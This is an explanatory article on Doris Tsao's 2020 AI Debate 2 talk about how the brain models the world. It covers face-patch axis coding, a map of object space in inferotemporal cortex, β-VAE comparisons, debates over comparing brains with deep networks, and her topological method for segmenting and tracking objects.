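# Doris Tsao at AI Debate 2 (December 2020): how the brain models the world, and what AI might learn from it

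## The December 2020 debate and the record of Tsao's talk

On 23 December 2020 the neuroscientist Doris Tsao gave a talk of about three minutes, titled "How the brain builds a model of the world: insights from neuro-science", at AI Debate 2, an online event on the future of artificial intelligence. Tsao was then a professor of biology at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a funder of biomedical research. She had won a MacArthur fellowship in 2018, according to Futurium's *Moving AI Forward* (2020), an announcement of the event on a European Commission website. Her field is systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of nerve cells work together, and she became known for experiments on how macaque monkeys recognise faces. Her interest in how the brain models the world predates that work. Her 2002 doctoral thesis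 at Harvard was on stereopsis, the perception of depth from the slightly different views of the two eyes, which is one way the brain turns flat images into a world of solid things. She has since moved to the University of California, Berkeley.

### The event

AI Debate 2 grew out of an argument about deep learning, the method behind most of the AI of the 2010s. In deep learning, an artificial neural network with many layers learns from data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the method, had debated Yoshua Bengio, one of its leading proponents, at Bengio's institute in Montreal in December 2019. According to the blogger gigasquid's *Thoughts on AI Debate 2*, Bengio held that deep learning could reach general AI within its own paradigm, while Marcus held that it would need help from other disciplines and from symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic, as in conventional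 software). The two were closer in practice than this summary suggests. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) described common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and disagreements over terminology and the history of the field.

A year later Marcus returned as moderator and co-organiser, with Vincent Boucher, president of Montreal.AI. Bengio did not attend. Marcus described the first debate as being about whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for artificial general intelligence. The new question, as the technology news site Synced quoted it, was "how can we take AI to the next level?" According to VentureBeat's *Leading computer scientists debate the next steps for AI in 2021*, Marcus listed what he saw as the faults of deep learning (too much data needed, poor transfer of knowledge to new domains, opacity, a lack of reasoning)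 and proposed combining learning algorithms with rule-based software. But he had filled the programme with people who worked on quite different things, and the debate was subtitled "An Interdisciplinary Approach".

Montreal.AI's event page, *AI Debate 2* (2020), divides the sixteen scholars who spoke into three panels. The first, "Architecture and Challenges", had seven computer scientists and engineers, including Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled images, and Judea Pearl, known for the mathematics of cause and effect. Tsao sat only on the second, "Insights from Neuroscience and Psychology". The third, "Towards AI we Can Trust", dealt with ethics, bias and policy.

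The titles of her four fellow panellists' talks show that they disagreed about what the brain could offer AI. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who then led the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle, called his talk "Don't look (anymore) at neuroscience for help with AI". Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who works between the two fields, spoke on "Leveraging neuro-technology for AI". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, spoke on System 1, his name for fast and automatic thinking, and Barbara Tversky, a psychologist who studies spatial reasoning, spoke on "Thinking with the Body and the World". Tsao's subtitle, "insights from neuro-science", put her on the opposite side from Koch.

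The three-minute talks left little room for any of this. *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2020) sets out what Judea Pearl would have said "had I been given six (6), instead of three (3) minutes". gigasquid, who watched live, thought the evening was "not really a debate" and more a showcase of ideas, with discussion that Marcus moderated capably. The organisers had scheduled three hours, and gigasquid also reports three, though Synced called it a four-hour event. The sixteen talks would have taken 48 minutes, so even a three-hour event left about two hours for introductions, discussion and questions, and a panellist may well have said more outside the prepared talk than in it.

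Tiernan Ray covered the event for ZDNet, and the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AI Debate 2* reprints the opening of his article. Marcus told viewers that 3,500 people had registered in advance, and 348 were watching on Facebook at the start. According to Marcus, the first debate had reached 30,000 people by the end of its night.

### The record of Tsao's contribution

The written accounts barely cover Tsao's talk, and none of them quotes it. VentureBeat reported only on Marcus and the first panel. Synced gave the first and third panels several paragraphs each but gave Tsao's, the second, a single sentence, which lists "how understanding feedback in brains could help build better AI systems" among the topics. Tsao has worked on feedback, in the sense of signals that run from later stages of the visual system back to earlier ones. But Synced didn't attribute the remark to anyone, and two other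 researchers on the panel also work on both the brain and computing, so attributing it to her would be a guess. The part of Ray's article that the Dukakis Institute reprinted ends with the third speaker of the first panel. Choe (2020), in *AI debate 2*, a set of notes from a laboratory that studies brain networks, highlighted Li, OpenAI researcher Ken Stanley, and an audience question that Choe thought the first panel had misunderstood.

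Montreal.AI's page links to separate recordings of the remarks of fifteen of the sixteen speakers, including Tsao, and Choe links to a recording of the whole evening. Montreal.AI's page for the 2019 debate, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, offers a full transcript, but its page for the second event does not. Pearl released an edited script five days later, Stanley provided slides, and the computer scientist Luis Lamb provided a closing statement and a long reading list. Under Tsao's name there is only the link to her video.

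That leaves the title and the assigned reading as the firm evidence of her subject. Both appear in the list of pre-readings that Boucher (2020), in *AI Debate 2*, issued on the day. The titles in the list were provisional, and Kahneman's changed from "How People Think about the Counterfactual and the Normal" to "System 1 is not non-symbolic", but Tsao's is the same on the event page. Her one reading is *The macaque face patch system: a turtle's underbelly for the brain*, a 2020 review that she wrote with Janis Hesse. A face patch is a small region of the visual brain where most cells respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. The title compares these regions to a soft place in a hard shell, where an experimenter can get in. Pearl wrote that he had proposed his own reading list, so Tsao probably chose hers as well. If so, she wanted the audience to read about a few small regions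 that respond to faces before hearing a talk about modelling the whole world, but the three-minute talk was not necessarily a summary of the review.

The evening ended with a question to all the panellists, "Where do you want AI to go?" gigasquid paraphrased ten of the answers without saying who gave them. They range from a fair global distribution of the costs and benefits of AI to a wish to understand the brain "in the most simple and beautiful way". The last answer could be Tsao's, but it could also have come from Koch or Marblestone, who were there too, or from someone outside neuroscience. Since gigasquid gave only a selection, Tsao's answer may not be on the list.

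Tsao has since discussed the same subjects at much greater length. In January 2022 she appeared on the podcast Brain Inspired with Tony Zador and Blake Richards, her fellow organisers of a conference called From Neuroscience to Artificially Intelligent Systems. *BI 125 Doris Tsao, Tony Zador, Blake Richards* (2022) lists their topics as evolution, innateness, learning and the prospects for using neuroscience to inspire new ideas in AI. A later conversation, Mindscape's *Doris Tsao on How the Brain Turns Vision Into the World*, moves from face recognition to how the brain constructs a model of the world, much like the progression from her 2020 reading to her 2020 title. These interviews are good evidence of what Tsao thinks, but her views may have changed with new experiments, so they are weak evidence of what she told the audience in 2020.

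### Deep networks, classifiers and models of the world

What a deep network does helps explain why "a model of the world" was a pointed phrase to use at an event about the limits of deep learning.

Such a network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a single number. In symbols, a unit with inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on computes

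*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a constant and *f* is a fixed simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a picture, the inputs to the first layer are the brightness values of the pixels. Engineers choose the number of layers and units. They do not choose the weights, which start out random and which training adjusts.

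Antikythera's *Learning* explains the training with bananas. Someone collects many images, some of bananas and some of other things, and labels each with a single bit that specifies which of two output units ought to become active. The network processes an image, a program measures the error *E* between the actual and the desired output, and every weight then moves a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error:

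Δ*w* = −*η* ∂*E*/∂*w*

with *η* setting the size of the step. After enough images the result is a banana detector. Nobody has written down what a banana looks like. In the kind of network most used for images, units in the early layers respond to simple local patterns and later ones to combinations of these, and the later responses become, in Antikythera's phrase, "increasingly invariant": they change less and less when the banana moves across the picture or the light dims.

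A banana detector is a classifier. It takes in an image and returns a number for each of its possible labels. Engineers usually read each number as the probability of that label given the image. Classifiers drove much of the excitement about deep learning in the 2010s, and ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, was their main benchmark.

Given a photograph of a mug half hidden behind a book, a good classifier completes its task by returning "mug" with high confidence. A person who glances at the same photograph also sees that there are two objects, that the edge between them belongs to the book, that the mug continues out of sight, that it is hollow and probably has a handle on the far side, and that it would slide if someone pushed the book. A model of the world, as used here, is an internal representation of the things in a scene, their properties and how they behave,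 which a brain or a machine can use to perceive, predict and act. One common way to make this precise is to let *s* stand for the state of the scene (which objects there are, where they are, how they move). The model then needs a rule for what image a given *s* would produce and a second rule for how *s* will change, including how it will change if the viewer does something. The brain or machine perceives by working backwards from the image to the *s* that probably caused it, and plans by running the second rule forwards.

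Pearl told the same audience that he would credit a system with "deep understanding" only if it could predict from what it sees, predict the effects of its actions, and work out what would have happened had it acted differently. The banana detector was trained only for a very narrow part of the first task.

This contrast can be overstated, though. Engineers can also train a deep network to predict the next frame of a video or the consequences of a robot's movements, and such a network has learned at least part of a model. Even a classifier that outputs a single word may hold more information than that word conveys. To tell "mug" from "bowl" reliably, it may have to represent shape, size and position in its middle layers. To find out whether a particular network or a monkey's brain has a model of the world, researchers therefore have to look inside it and test what it can do.

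In the monkey, one place to look is inferotemporal (IT) cortex. Visual signals reach the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, then pass through a series of areas towards the temporal lobe, at the side. IT cortex is the late stage of this pathway. Chen Institute's *Fixed or Flexible?*, a news item on Tsao's more recent research, calls it "a critical center in the brain for the recognition of objects". Cells near the start of the pathway respond to something like an edge at one spot in the field of view, while many cells in IT cortex respond to whole objects over a much larger part of that field. The face patches are in IT cortex.

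On this description, IT cortex resembles the last layers of a classifier more than a model of the world. If a cell fires whenever a face comes into view, its firing is good evidence that the monkey's brain has registered a face. But a model of the world also includes where that face stops and the wall behind it starts, whether it is the same face that was there a second ago, and what it will do next. None of this can be inferred from the cell's firing. Tsao's title was about how the brain models the world, but the paper she set was about IT cortex, the part of the brain best known for recognition.

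## How the brain represents faces and objects

In *The macaque face patch system*, the review that Tsao assigned, Hesse and Tsao (2020) describe objects as what we perceive, remember and think about, calling them "the fundamental currency of our consciousness". They present the face patches as an "archetypal object recognition system" and suggest that the patches may also help to explain higher cognition. If they are right, the rest of IT cortex should represent objects such as cups and chairs in the same way that the patches represent faces, but with different features.

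Faces suit this purpose because they all have the same parts in about the same places, so an experimenter can describe one quite fully with a short list of numbers. Tsao pointed out in an earlier review, *The Macaque Face Patch System* (2014), that the components of the computation also lie in separate places in the brain, which lets researchers study them one at a time.

### Finding and testing the patches

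Charles Gross discovered face-selective cells in macaque IT cortex in the early 1970s and reported that they were scattered at random. In Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces*, Tsao describes showing a monkey pictures of faces and other objects during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity by changes in the blood supply. Several areas of IT cortex responded more to the faces. She and her colleagues published the result in 2003.

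An fMRI signal pools the activity of a great many cells, so a "face area" might have held only a small surplus of face cells. Tsao's group therefore lowered electrodes into the patches and recorded from cells one by one. Their measure of selectivity compares *F*, a cell's average response to faces, with *N*, its average response to other things:

selectivity = (*F* − *N*) / (*F* + *N*)

A score of one third means the cell responds twice as strongly to faces. According to Tsao, 97% of the middle-patch cells that responded to images at all reached that score.

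*The macaque face patch system* summarises later experiments that showed how the patches work together. In 2008 the group stimulated a patch electrically during fMRI and found that the patches are strongly and specifically connected to one another. In 2010 Winrich Freiwald and Tsao found that the patches form a sequence. Cells in a middle patch respond to faces at particular angles, cells in the next patch forward respond alike to left and right profiles, and cells in the frontmost patch, AM, respond to a particular person over a wide range of angles. This last response is hard to compute because two views of one head can differ more, pixel by pixel, than front views of two people.

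The face patches also depend on experience. Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop them, though they did develop regions for other categories.

### The axis code

None of this explains what a face cell's firing rate means. On one long-standing hypothesis, each cell has a favourite face, an exemplar, and fires less the more a face differs from it. Tsao's group proposed an axis code instead, in which a cell measures how far a face lies along one direction in a space of features:

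response = **a** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of numbers that gives the face's position, **a** is the cell's preferred direction, and *b* is the cell's response to the average face. The dot means multiplying each number in **x** by the matching number in **a** and adding up the products.

Take a space with only two features, the width of the face and the height of the hairline, both measured from the average. Face P is wide with an average hairline, (1, 0). Face Q has average width and a high hairline, (0, 2). Suppose cell A has **a** = (4, 2) and *b* = 10 spikes per second. Its responses are

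P: 4×1 + 2×0 + 10 = 14  
Q: 4×0 + 2×2 + 10 = 14

The cell responds identically to P and Q because the step from P to Q, (−1, 2), is at right angles to its preferred direction. Any step at right angles to that direction leaves its response unchanged. A second cell, B, with **a** = (1, 3) and the same *b*, fires at 11 for P and 16 for Q. The two cells' responses to a face give two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is the face's exact position. Two cells can therefore identify every face in the space, though neither stands for P or Q. Real cells are noisy and real faces need more features, so in practice it takes many more cells.

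Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, tested this on 205 cells in two monkeys, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in AM. To build their face space, they marked 58 landmarks by hand, such as points on the eyes and jaw, on each of 200 photographs. The landmarks' positions gave the shape of each face. They then warped every face to the average shape, and what remained was its appearance (roughly, its shading and texture). They kept the 25 shape dimensions and 25 appearance dimensions along which the faces varied most, and generated 2,000 new faces from random points in this 50-dimensional space. Cells in the middle patches responded mostly to shape, and cells in AM mostly to appearance.

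To decode a face, Chang and Tsao fitted the formula to the responses to 1,999 faces, then used it in reverse to reconstruct the face left out from the responses to it. The reconstructions closely resemble the originals. The decoder picked the right face from 40 about 75% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. This was easier than reading a face from a monkey's brain in daily life, because every test face came from the same 50-dimensional space that the decoder used, and the researchers recorded the cells one after another and pooled them afterwards.

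In the stronger test, the researchers looked for faces that a cell should not distinguish. While still recording from the cell, they worked out its preferred direction and generated faces that varied along it and at right angles to it. The cells responded very differently to faces that varied along the preferred direction, but almost identically to faces that varied at right angles to it, even when those faces looked nothing alike. An exemplar cell would have fired less as faces moved away from its preferred face in any direction. Across 32 cells, the axis model explained 57% of the variation in responses and the exemplar model 42%. Because of noise in the recordings, the most a model could explain was about 71%.

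Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary also titled *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected to the claim that this work had "cracked the code". They wrote that researchers had long proposed that populations of cells represent individual faces, and that the idea of one cell per face was a straw man. This is a fair complaint about novelty, but it doesn't challenge the measurements, and the general idea of population coding doesn't predict which faces will produce the same response in a given cell.

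There is also doubt about what the axes are. Most of Chang and Tsao's dimensions change several parts of the face at once. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between realistic images of different monkeys. Cells in AM responded mainly to single features and hardly at all to particular combinations. This fits the way the axis code adds up contributions, but it suggests that many cells' preferred directions are more local than a space built from whole faces would imply.

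### From face space to object space

Helicopters and teacups don't have the 58 landmarks that can be marked on a face. To extend the axis code to objects in general, the group therefore used a method from AI to turn pictures into coordinates.

The work began with a region of IT cortex outside all the known patches. Pinglei Bao, a postdoctoral researcher in Tsao's laboratory, stimulated it electrically and found that it belonged to a chain of three connected regions, which he named the "no man's land" network. According to Caltech Magazine's *Object Lesson*, its cells responded to spiders, helicopters and chairs and hardly at all to faces. The preferred objects all had thin protrusions.

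In *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex*, Bao, She and colleagues (2020) passed 1,224 images (51 objects from 24 angles each) through AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They recorded the activity of its sixth layer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Fifty dimensions captured 85% of the variation. The first ran from stubby to spiky objects and the second from animate to inanimate ones.

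These two dimensions divide the space into quarters. Faces are stubby and animate, bodies are spiky and animate, and the objects that excited the no man's land network are spiky and inanimate. No known region matched the last quarter, stubby inanimate things such as radios and cups. Bao showed the monkeys such objects and found regions that responded to them. To Bao's knowledge, this was the first time a deep network had led to a correct prediction of something unknown about the brain. All four networks repeat over three stages, and cells' responses depend less on the angle of view at later stages.

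Single cells again followed the axis formula, though less closely than face cells had. The formula accounted for 49% of the variation in their responses, or 56% of the variation not due to noise. The researchers used the responses of 482 cells to estimate the coordinates of an object left out of the fitting, then searched a large collection of other pictures for the one with the nearest coordinates. The pictures they found are similar in general form to what the monkey saw. This is a looser kind of reconstruction than the one for faces, because it can only return a picture already in the collection.

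The map's labels depend partly on the images used. With a different set of 1,593 images, the second dimension separated curved from rectilinear shapes and no longer clearly separated animals from things. Silhouettes and meaningless "fake objects" produced the same layout in the brain, so the map seems to depend more on shape than on meaning. Only the first two dimensions had a visible layout in the cortex, but *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* argues for a map with many more. It is also unclear how far the map applies to people, according to *The spatial and temporal structure of visual object space*, a description on researchportal.be of a project to find out. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) applied the same AlexNet coordinates to tree shrews, small mammals only distantly related to monkeys,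 and found cells that prefer different sectors of the space, including the face sector.

If faces are one region of a general map, face cells should need no special rule for faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* supports this. It fitted a network's features to cells' responses to ordinary objects only, and the fit predicted which face-like objects would excite the cells. But *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026), which used the face patches to compare general-purpose and face-specific accounts, found that the code can change quickly across a whole population of cells. In that case, **a** is not a permanent property of a cell. Chang and Tsao's decoder used responses over a quarter of a second, long enough to average over such a change.

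### Learning the axes without labels

AlexNet learned from more than a million labelled photographs, but monkeys get no such labels. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network could find the axes of face cells from images alone. Tsao and several DeepMind researchers were among the co-authors. A preprint by Higgins and colleagues (2020) was public six months before the debate.

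Their network, a β-VAE, has two halves. An encoder compresses each picture into a few numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the picture from them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + *β* × penalty

where the penalty pushes the numbers to vary independently of one another. A large *β* makes the network give up some detail to keep its dimensions separate. With faces, one unit may come to control the thickness of the hair and another the smile, although nobody has told the network about either.

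The researchers compared such units with 159 cells from AM, testing whether a single unit could predict a cell's responses or whether a mixture of units was needed. The β-VAE matched cells one to one better than any other model they tested, including Chang and Tsao's hand-built space and a large network trained to recognise faces. Across 400 versions of the β-VAE, the better a version separated its dimensions, the better it matched the cells (a correlation of 0.96). The decoder could rebuild recognisable versions of faces that were new to it from twelve cells, while the two closest models needed 27 and 30.

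So labels are not necessary for a code of this kind, which removes one reason to doubt that brains and networks could arrive at it in similar ways. The result is weaker evidence that the brain learns like a β-VAE, because the units captured only part of what the cells represent. The hand-built space still explained more of the population's activity when all its dimensions were used, and a single unit explained over half of what all fifty hand-built dimensions did for only about a tenth of the cells. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* applied the same approach to the human face network and found that the learned dimensions seemed to miss fine details such as the relative position of the eyes.

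The training pictures were also unusually tidy, with frontal faces centred, cropped and pasted on plain grey. The cropping had already separated each face from its background, which a monkey's visual system must do for itself.

### Does a shared code hold a lesson for AI?

When Chang and Tsao's paper came out, Tsao told Medical Xpress (2017) that the code "could inspire new machine learning algorithms for recognizing faces", and suggested that the same approach could reveal what units in deep networks encode. The first suggestion depends on the brain having something the networks lack, but the second depends only on the two being similar enough for one method to work on both.

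The 2020 results fit the second better. AlexNet's makers trained it to label photographs, without recordings from IT cortex, yet its sixth layer supplied the coordinates of the monkey's map. Here neuroscientists learned from AI. None of the three studies used a property of the recorded cells to build a network that performs better. Biology did influence the networks, but in old and general ways. The layered design of image networks draws a good deal on early models of the visual cortex, and Higgins and colleagues say that high-level neuroscience principles guided the original development of the β-VAE.

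Some of the resemblance may not come from learning. In a 2020 abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, Song and colleagues reported face-selective units in an AlexNet with scrambled weights. Monkeys that had never seen faces, however, did not develop face patches. Face-selective units are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what a monkey learns.

A more basic worry is that the usual comparisons are too forgiving. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) uses the standard procedure. If *X* holds a network's responses to a set of images and *Y* the brain's, the researcher looks for the table of weights *W* that minimises

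‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

and then checks how well *XW* predicts the brain's responses to new images. The second term discourages large weights. But *W* can still stretch and mix the network's units freely, so a good score shows that the information is present in the network, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the network arranges or uses the information as the brain does.

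*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) collects the objections. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such scores partly reflect how well a network suits the biases of linear regression. Bowers and colleagues doubt that evolution optimised vision for classifying objects, and argue that a network can score well with features unlike the brain's. For example, if every cat in the test set has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, a network that relies on fur will group the pictures in the same way as a brain that relies on outline. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) similarly argues that when models of behaviour are fitted with enough freedom, the one that fits best may not be the right one.

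Two networks can also perform identically but use different codes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows this mathematically for deep linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums. For example, a network with two layers of weights computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *MW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*M*⁻¹, for any invertible *M*, leaves every output the same but can change the middle layer's responses. The β-VAE study has an advantage over most of the field here because mixing the cells' responses together lowers its one-to-one measure but would not lower the usual kind of regression score.

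*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) argues that higher performance may even make networks worse models of the brain. It draws on a 2023 paper reporting that networks optimised for performance were becoming worse models of IT cortex. If so, AI has got better at the task while moving away from the brain's solution, which is a problem for the view that engineers need to copy it.

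Defenders of the comparison have responded with harder tests. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) bases its standard on the transformations that map one animal's responses onto another's, so a model gets no more freedom in fitting than a second brain would. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) goes beyond prediction by using a model to guide electrical stimulation that changes the animal's behavior. Bao's discovery of the stubby regions is also a harder test, because flexible fitting could not have created a new region in a monkey's brain. Still, eight other networks also gave usable versions of the object space, so the discovery provides little evidence about which network is most like IT cortex.

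Researchers have also begun to build networks that learn in more brain-like ways. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) tested networks based on predictive coding, the theory that each stage of the brain predicts its input and learns from the errors. Their similarity to human visual cortex, measured by fMRI in seven regions, matched or exceeded that of established vision networks, except in the versions that followed the classic theory most strictly, which scored lower. Control versions trained by backpropagation, the standard method of deep learning, also scored high. The similarity may therefore come from the architecture rather than the learning rule, so the score would give an engineer little help in choosing between learning rules.

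## How the brain separates objects and uses feedback

The visual system separates a face from its background through segmentation, which divides an image into the objects and surfaces that produced it. Unlike classification, segmentation does not require identifying the objects. A person watching an unfamiliar gadget slide across a table can tell where the gadget ends and the table begins.

On Brain Inspired, in January 2022, Tsao said that how the brain separates objects had "obsessed" her for a long time, and she joked that her work on faces had been a 20-year detour. So her interest probably predates the debate, though no record shows that she discussed segmentation in her talk. Her solution appeared as a preprint, *A topological solution to object segmentation and tracking* (2021), seven months after the debate, and Tsao and Tsao (2022) is the published version. Her co-author is her father,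 the mathematician Thomas Tsao. She told Mindscape that the idea went back to a topology textbook she brought home as an undergraduate, which he then studied.

### A mug behind a book

Suppose the mug half hidden behind a book is blue with a white stripe. The book is nearly the same blue and stands half a metre in front of the mug, hiding its left half. A program that groups pixels by colour would join part of the mug to the book, because neighbouring pixels on either side of the book's right-hand edge almost match. It would also separate the stripe from the rest of the mug, because the stripe differs sharply in colour from the glaze around it. If the viewer then steps to the right, nearly every pixel changes and more of the mug comes into view, including the handle, yet the viewer still sees the same mug.

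Tracking the mug through such changes is a problem that researchers have traditionally treated separately from segmentation. On Brain Inspired, Tsao argued that the brain's code for tracking must differ from anything neuroscientists now understand, because it has to be dynamic, expanding with an object that becomes twice as big in the image. Software can mark all the pixels of an object with one colour, and she wanted to know what the brain uses instead. The axis code can't be the answer, because it gives an object's position in a space of features without specifying which parts of the image the object covers.

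### What a moving viewer can work out

Tsao and Tsao build on the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who thought that theories of vision overstated the role of the nervous system and gave too little weight to the information in the light that reaches the eye. A moving viewer receives a series of slightly different views, and the differences between them carry information that no single view has.

Suppose the viewer steps 1 cm, the book is 50 cm away and the mug is 1 m away. The book's edge shifts across the field of view by about 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 radians, and the mug shifts by 0.01/1 = 0.01 radians. The edge therefore slides across the mug's image by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, and uncovers a strip of mug about 1 cm wide that has no counterpart in the earlier view.

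No new surface comes into view at the white stripe. The stripe and the glaze lie on the same surface, so a smooth stretching turns the earlier view of both into the later one. Mathematicians call a smooth mapping that can also be smoothly reversed a diffeomorphism. There is a diffeomorphism on both sides of the stripe's edge, but only on the book's side of the book's edge, because more of the mug has come into view on the other side. This difference distinguishes markings from the borders of objects, and it also identifies which side owns the border, meaning which surface is in front.

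Rounded objects complicate the test, because a sliver of a ball's own surface also comes into view when the viewer moves. If the viewer moves a small distance *ε*, the sliver's width is proportional to *ε*², while the width of the uncovered background is proportional to *ε*. Moving a tenth as far makes the strip of background ten times narrower and the sliver a hundred times narrower, so a small enough step makes it possible to tell them apart.

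The program that Tsao and Tsao wrote applies the test to successive frames of a video:

1. It finds all the edges with a standard edge detector and gives every enclosed region its own label. At this stage the stripe and the glaze count as different things.
2. At sampled points along the edges, it looks for a warp from one frame to the next, separately on each side. If the two warps are the same, the edge is a marking. If they differ, it is an object's border, and its owner is the side that the warp reproduces without gaps.
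3. It erases the markings by merging the regions on either side of them.
4. It carries each label forward to any region of the next frame that contains a warped copy of a patch from the labelled surface.

The second step does most of the work. Close to any point, a smooth warp is approximately an affine one, which six numbers describe:

*x*′ = *a*₁₁*x* + *a*₁₂*y* + *t*₁  
*y*′ = *a*₂₁*x* + *a*₂₂*y* + *t*₂

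The *t*'s shift the patch, and the *a*'s rotate, stretch and skew it. To find the six numbers, the program measures the first patch with 18 filters, which resemble the edge-sensitive cells of early visual cortex. It then warps the filters over the second patch until they give the same readings. In symbols, it minimises

*E*(**p**) = ‖**m**′(**p**) − **m**‖²

where **m** holds the readings from the first patch and **m**′(**p**) the readings from the second through filters warped by the six numbers **p**. Tsao gave Mindscape the simplest case. If the image has moved by ten pixels, moving the filter by ten pixels restores the original measurement.

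The fourth step links views of the same object even when they have nothing in common. The front and back views of a horse share no patch of skin, but the front view overlaps with a view from slightly to the side, which overlaps with the next, and so on round to the tail. Two patches belong to the same surface if a chain of overlaps connects them. The program can then go back and give one label to pieces that an obstacle separated in some frames, such as parts of an animal walking behind a fence, if a chain through other frames connects them.

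Tsao and Tsao prove that the relations between views faithfully reflect the scene. If a patch of surface is visible from two viewpoints, a diffeomorphism connects its two images, and a mapping of the right kind between two images specifies a patch of surface. They also prove that the border of an object in front of another always shows the one-sided breakdown for some small movement. The proofs assume that the world consists of smooth, textured surfaces under locally constant lighting, and that the viewpoint moves. Under these assumptions, a sequence of views contains enough information without learning, whereas many researchers had held that flattening the world onto the retina loses so much that a viewer must learn from long experience how to fill in the rest. Because the proofs concern ideal images, they don't settle whether a noisy camera or a brain can extract that information.

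In a modest demonstration, the program processed a synthetic video of 160 frames in which a bear and three leaves, each with a marking inside its outline, changed shape and passed in front of one another. It sampled 100 points per frame and made 13 segmentation mistakes, compared with the 640 that leaving every marking in place would have produced. Tracking removed all 13. About five measurements were enough to place a surface correctly, and Tsao and Tsao estimate that a typical object in view for 100 frames would offer 10,000. But the video suited the method, because it had no noise and the researchers had animated the objects with affine transformations, the kind of warp the program searches for.

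They also gave several deep classification networks the bear image at four stages of processing. A person sees a bear at every stage, but the networks gave three or four different answers and were reliably right only about the last version, after the program had removed the clutter and the marking.

### Models that learn to segment

The strongest objection to all this is that engineers have had great success with training. Meta's Segment Anything Model, from 2023, learned from more than a billion outlines in 11 million photographs, and it can outline things in an ordinary photograph without having a name for them. Its successor SAM 2, from 2024, follows an object through a video after a single click, and its memory of earlier frames often lets it find the object again after something has hidden it. SAM 3, from 2025, marks and tracks everything that fits a short phrase. These models work on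 real footage, and nobody had to build diffeomorphisms into them. The topological program does not yet work on real footage, and because it compares successive frames, it loses an object that disappears completely and returns.

Tsao's first reply, made on Mindscape, was that her theory needs no training data. She described the usual approach in computer vision as supplying lots of it "and then you just magically learn". Tsao and Tsao are more cautious in the paper, where they expect that learning will almost certainly be essential for real video, for example to handle thin shapes such as chair legs and to recognise an object that comes back into view. How much a system has to learn, and from what, is still in dispute.

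Tsao said on Brain Inspired that once a visual system can track an object, it gets "millions, billions of training samples for free", because tracking identifies each new view as another example of the same object. This would help with a weakness in one popular form of learning without labels, in which a network learns to represent two views of a scene alike. If the scene contains a dog and a car, the network should match dog with dog and car with car, and tracking would provide those pairs. The contrast with trained models is smaller than the billion outlines suggest, though, because the Segment Anything Model itself drew most of them after people had drawn or corrected several million.

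The second part of the reply is robustness, and the evidence for it is thinner. Tsao and Tsao ran a recent tracking system on their synthetic video and called the results "extremely disappointing". But that system was available by 2022 and wasn't built for footage like theirs, so the result gives little idea of how SAM 2 or SAM 3 would do. *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports a newer finding that primate brains shift their spatial coordinates during an optical illusion and AI vision networks do not. However, a network could miss an illusion and still separate a mug from a book. The trained models have the stronger case on present performance, but the geometric theory still has a good case on efficiency, since infants learn to see objects without anyone outlining them.

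The brain may also work this way. Some cells in visual cortex respond to an edge differently depending on which side it belongs to, which is what the program's second step computes. Tsao and Tsao predict that areas of the brain that still hold a map of the visual field combine these signals over time into lasting labels for objects. They don't know what signal ties the pieces of one object together.

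### The face–vase argument for feedback

Tsao's argument about feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones also centres on edge ownership. She explained the argument on Mindscape, in a conversation recorded after the 2022 paper, using the picture that a viewer can see as either a vase or two faces in profile.

What the viewer sees can vary in three ways: whether the picture shows a vase or faces, which of these owns the left edge, and which owns the right edge. Of the eight possible combinations, people see only two, a vase that owns both edges or faces that own both. Yet an early brain area, V2, codes edge ownership while a later area codes identity, and the V2 cell for the left edge does not communicate directly with the V2 cell for the right. Tsao asked how their signals always end up consistent.

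One possible answer is the generative account of perception, the hypothesis that the brain's own model produces what we consciously see and sensory input corrects it. Tsao compared the model to a video game engine with knobs that the input turns. In this account, signals travel forward from the eye until a later area settles on the interpretation "vase". Feedback then travels back, and the earlier areas generate the details to match. The two edges agree because both come from the same interpretation, and the model cannot produce a vase that owns only its left edge. When someone sees a face in a cloud, the same process would make V2 produce the edges of a face and V1, the primary visual cortex, darken the spot where an eye should be. The wiring for this exists, since almost every connection between areas runs in both directions.

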